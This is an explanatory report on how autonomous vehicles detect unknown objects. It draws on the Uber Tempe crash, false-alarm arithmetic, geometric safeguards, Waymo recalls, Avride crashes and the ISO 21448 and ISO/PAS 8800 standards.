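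The woman belonged to a known class, "pedestrian", so the crash was not caused by a failure to recognise an unknown object. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her correctly. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It gave the probable cause as the safety operator looking at a phone instead of monitoring the road, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

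The car also lacked an independent safeguard, because Uber's system switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different case.

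### How many flags would be false?

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, but a fixed delay was a dangerous way to deal with them. If a car detects 20 known objects per frame at 10 frames a second, and its OOD threshold rejects the usual 5% of them, it produces 20 × 10 × 0.05 = 10 false flags a second.

Suppose also that one boxed object in 1,000 is unknown and that the score catches 63% of unknown objects, which is about the share ALOOD catches among those that already have a box. Of 100,000 boxed objects, 100 are unknown, and the score flags 63 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 known objects. Only 63 of the 5,058 flags, or 1.2%, are correct.

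For half of its flags to be right, the system would have to reject no more than about 0.06% of known objects while still catching 63% of unknown ones. PLUM's false-alarm bound limits how many known objects the test rejects, but it doesn't control how many of the flags are right.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three consecutive flags on the same object. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive flags on a known object would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and false alarms would drop from 10 a second to one every 40 seconds. An unknown object would trigger an alarm with a probability of 0.63³, or 25%, in any three frames and about 75% within a second. Two thirds of the alarms would be correct.

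But the errors are not independent, because a van with an unusual shape still has that shape a tenth of a second later. Lee and colleagues found that wrong rejections are concentrated in boxes of certain sizes and at the image border, and a distant car can keep a small box for many frames. Suppose each false flag has an 80% chance of repeating in the next frame. The probability of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, which still gives 6.4 false alarms a second. Even if every flag on an unknown object repeated, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

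Waiting for the third flag also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres. A label that keeps changing, as it did in Tempe, could reset the count repeatedly. Averaging the OOD score over an object's whole track would avoid the resets, but not the repeated errors. To measure how much any such rule helps, engineers have to count false alarms per hour on recorded drives, because an error rate per box doesn't account for the repetition.

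The vehicle can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A single "unknown" label might justify easing off the accelerator or leaving more room, but hard braking should require stronger evidence that something solid is in the way.

### Safeguards that need no class

Geometry can supply some of that evidence. An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one contains something. A laser beam that ends in a cell raises its probability, and a beam that passes through lowers it. With a starting probability of 50%, the usual update is

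$$\ln\frac{P_t}{1-P_t}=\ln\frac{P_{t-1}}{1-P_{t-1}}+\ln\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

where P_t is the cell's probability after reading t and q_t is the probability that the new reading would give on its own. Three readings of 70% multiply the odds by 7/3 each time, which raises the probability from 50% to 93%. The armchair fills its cells whether the detector labels it "vehicle", "unknown" or nothing at all.

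Free-space estimation identifies ground that the sensors have confirmed to be clear, and the planner keeps the car within it. Where there is no data, this gives a different result from detecting occupied space. A dark object that reflects almost no laser light may not register as occupied, but the ground under it does not register as clear either, so a planner that requires confirmed free space would avoid it.

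Motion cues come from comparing successive scans or images and subtracting the car's own movement. Anything that still appears to move is given a speed, whatever its class. This would help with a person whose label keeps changing, but not with a stationary armchair.

There is a strong case for relying on geometry because detectors miss so many unknown objects. CenterPoint boxed only about one in eight of those in nuScenes. A sensible design would use known classes to inform prediction but never mark space as free based on a class label when geometry shows it is occupied. If a segmentation network labels the armchair "road", as in the scan from Li and colleagues, the cells it occupies should still be marked as occupied.

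Geometry has its own blind spots:

- **Flat hazards:** floodwater may look like a level surface. Software that removes all points within 15 centimetres of the road as "ground" also removes a brick or a plank.
- **Thin objects:** beams 0.2° apart are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so a horizontal chain can hang between two of them.
- **Harmless objects:** steam, tall grass and plastic bags can fill cells just as a concrete block does.
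- **Overhanging objects:** a grid that records only positions on the ground cannot distinguish a low branch from a high one.

The grid's update also treats readings as independent, so a cloud of steam that appears in several scans can be marked as occupied with as much confidence as a wall. Using geometry reduces the dependence on class labels, but the planner must still determine what the car can drive through or over.

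### Computing time and power

An OOD method has to share the vehicle's computer with the rest of the stack. At 10 frames a second, the whole stack has 100 milliseconds per frame if it processes one frame at a time. SAM3-O2D2 alone takes about 100 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre GPU.

Smaller models can fit within tight time and power limits. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD to 75 frames a second on an embedded computer, cutting the time per frame from 240 milliseconds to 13. A car at 45 mph travels about 4.8 metres in 240 milliseconds and about 27 centimetres in 13. The faster version used 0.44 joules per frame and drew an average of 33 watts at full speed.

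Moving a model to vehicle hardware can also break it. When de Martino and colleagues compiled the feature network at half precision for the embedded computer, its attention step became numerically unstable, and the output bore almost no resemblance to the original network's. The same step worked on a desktop graphics card. They fixed the problem by replacing the step with a more explicit version, but engineers still need to repeat accuracy tests on the computer that will go into the car.

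### Weighing objects by danger

Being unknown and being dangerous are different properties. In their survey of street scenes, Huang and colleagues separate abnormal things from normal ones that still need a driver's attention, such as a traffic light turning yellow. A tree lying across the road belongs to a known class, "vegetation", but is dangerous because of its position. A sculpture on the pavement that belongs to no known class is usually harmless.

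This is why the detector from Taha and colleagues sorts objects into "harmful" and "harmless" using a danger zone ahead of the car. The test included 11 kinds of object that were not in the training data, such as barrels, hay bales and shopping bags.

| Objects in the test | Harmful: AP | Harmless: AP |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 74% | 88% |
| Unfamiliar, ignoring boxes that match no object | 71% | 73% |
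| Unfamiliar, counting all those boxes as errors | 65% | 35% |

The detector did nearly as well on unfamiliar harmful objects as on familiar ones. The last row is a strict measure, because it counts every box drawn on empty background as an error on unfamiliar objects. The most common confusion was labelling an object harmful one or two frames before it entered the zone, which is a fairly safe mistake.

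The zone is too simple for fast roads. Apart from a fixed minimum, its length is the distance travelled in two seconds, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), a car travels 60 metres in two seconds, but stopping at 7 m/s² takes 64 metres, even without reaction time.

A system can account more directly for how serious each error is. Erlygin and colleagues estimate the risk of each kind of open set error and add the risks together with separate weights, which can represent the errors' relative seriousness. The table shows two invented objects that a system has labelled "vehicle". In the last column, accepting an unknown object as a known class has five times the weight of confusing two known classes.

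| Vehicle | Person | Unknown | Risk, equal weights | Risk, unknown weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second object is the riskier decision with equal weights, but the first is riskier with the higher weight. Erlygin and colleagues tuned their weights to rank errors in images, sound and text, not to reflect how harmful a collision would be. A driving system would need weights that also depend on speed, position and class, since mistaking a person for a vehicle can be just as serious as accepting an unknown object.

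### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had to correct errors of this kind. Several of its safety defect reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe how its cars handled obstacles.

In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision: the pole stood within the road boundaries without a hard road edge on the map, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Since the system had scored the pole, it had evidently detected something. It misjudged how much the object mattered, and a gap in the map removed a second safeguard.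 Waymo updated the software and the map.

The next recall concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and describes 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. Failure to recognise an unknown object may have contributed, but the explanation is too broad to show whether it did. For example, a chain might have returned too few laser points, or the software might have detected it and judged it harmless.

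A flood in April 2026 gives a clearer case, in which the response failed rather than the detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The water swept the car away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. As a first remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the 3,791 recalled vehicles could drive if the flood risk was high.

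Waymo's other 2026 recalls have less to do with unknown objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered freeway construction zones, in some cases by driving between cones. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car can recognise every cone and still miss that together they close a lane. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

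### Other crashes with objects

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes involving cars from Avride, another developer of self-driving cars (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). Some of these cars also hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane, but the investigators had not yet established whether recognition, prediction or planning was at fault.

Detecting an object is not enough to avoid hitting it. In a separate crash in March 2026, an Avride car detected a traffic sign lying in its lane and moved left, but its right front still hit the sign, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The car may have estimated the sign's extent wrongly or moved too late, and a better "unknown" label would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

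Espeland analysed 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with automated driving systems, reported between July 2021 and June 2025. Of these, 144 were single-vehicle frontal impacts, and 77% of those involved stationary or other objects rather than people, animals or parked vehicles. Among the 106 frontal crashes without a safety driver, debris accounted for 17%, chains, cables and ropes for 12%, and automatic gate arms for 10%.

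A fixed class list could easily leave out objects like these, so the counts justify testing for them. The counts do not show how often recognition failed, because a crash report can name the object without recording the label the software gave it. They also give no rate per mile, so they cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

### What the safety standards ask

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Under the standard, a detector that works as designed but has no class for armchairs has a functional insufficiency. An armchair in the lane is a triggering condition, which turns that insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

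The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, so an armchair in the road is a known hazardous scenario once an engineer has thought of it, even if the detector has no class for it. Likewise, chains became a known hazard for Waymo after its vehicles' first few collisions with them.

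Test driving alone is a slow way to find unknown scenarios. Suppose there are 100 kinds of rare hazard, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million kilometres on average. In 3 million kilometres of testing, it would meet about 26 of the 100 kinds on average. After that, it would still meet one of the other 74 about once every 135,000 kilometres. Developers therefore also need simulation, deliberate searches for difficult cases and monitoring after release.

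ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, support their safety claims with evidence, and plan how to monitor the component in service. For an object detector, the evidence should include tests on objects outside the class list and an account of what the rest of the vehicle does when the detector misses one.

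Neither document sets a required AUROC or a maximum number of missed unknown objects. Manufacturers have to define and justify their own criteria. Given the false-alarm arithmetic, a useful criterion would probably cover the vehicle's behaviour as well as the detector's score.

US rules are also changing. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) seeks public comments on interim guidance for commercial deployment exemptions for automated vehicles. It follows an April 2025 federal framework that aims to prioritise safety and remove regulatory barriers.
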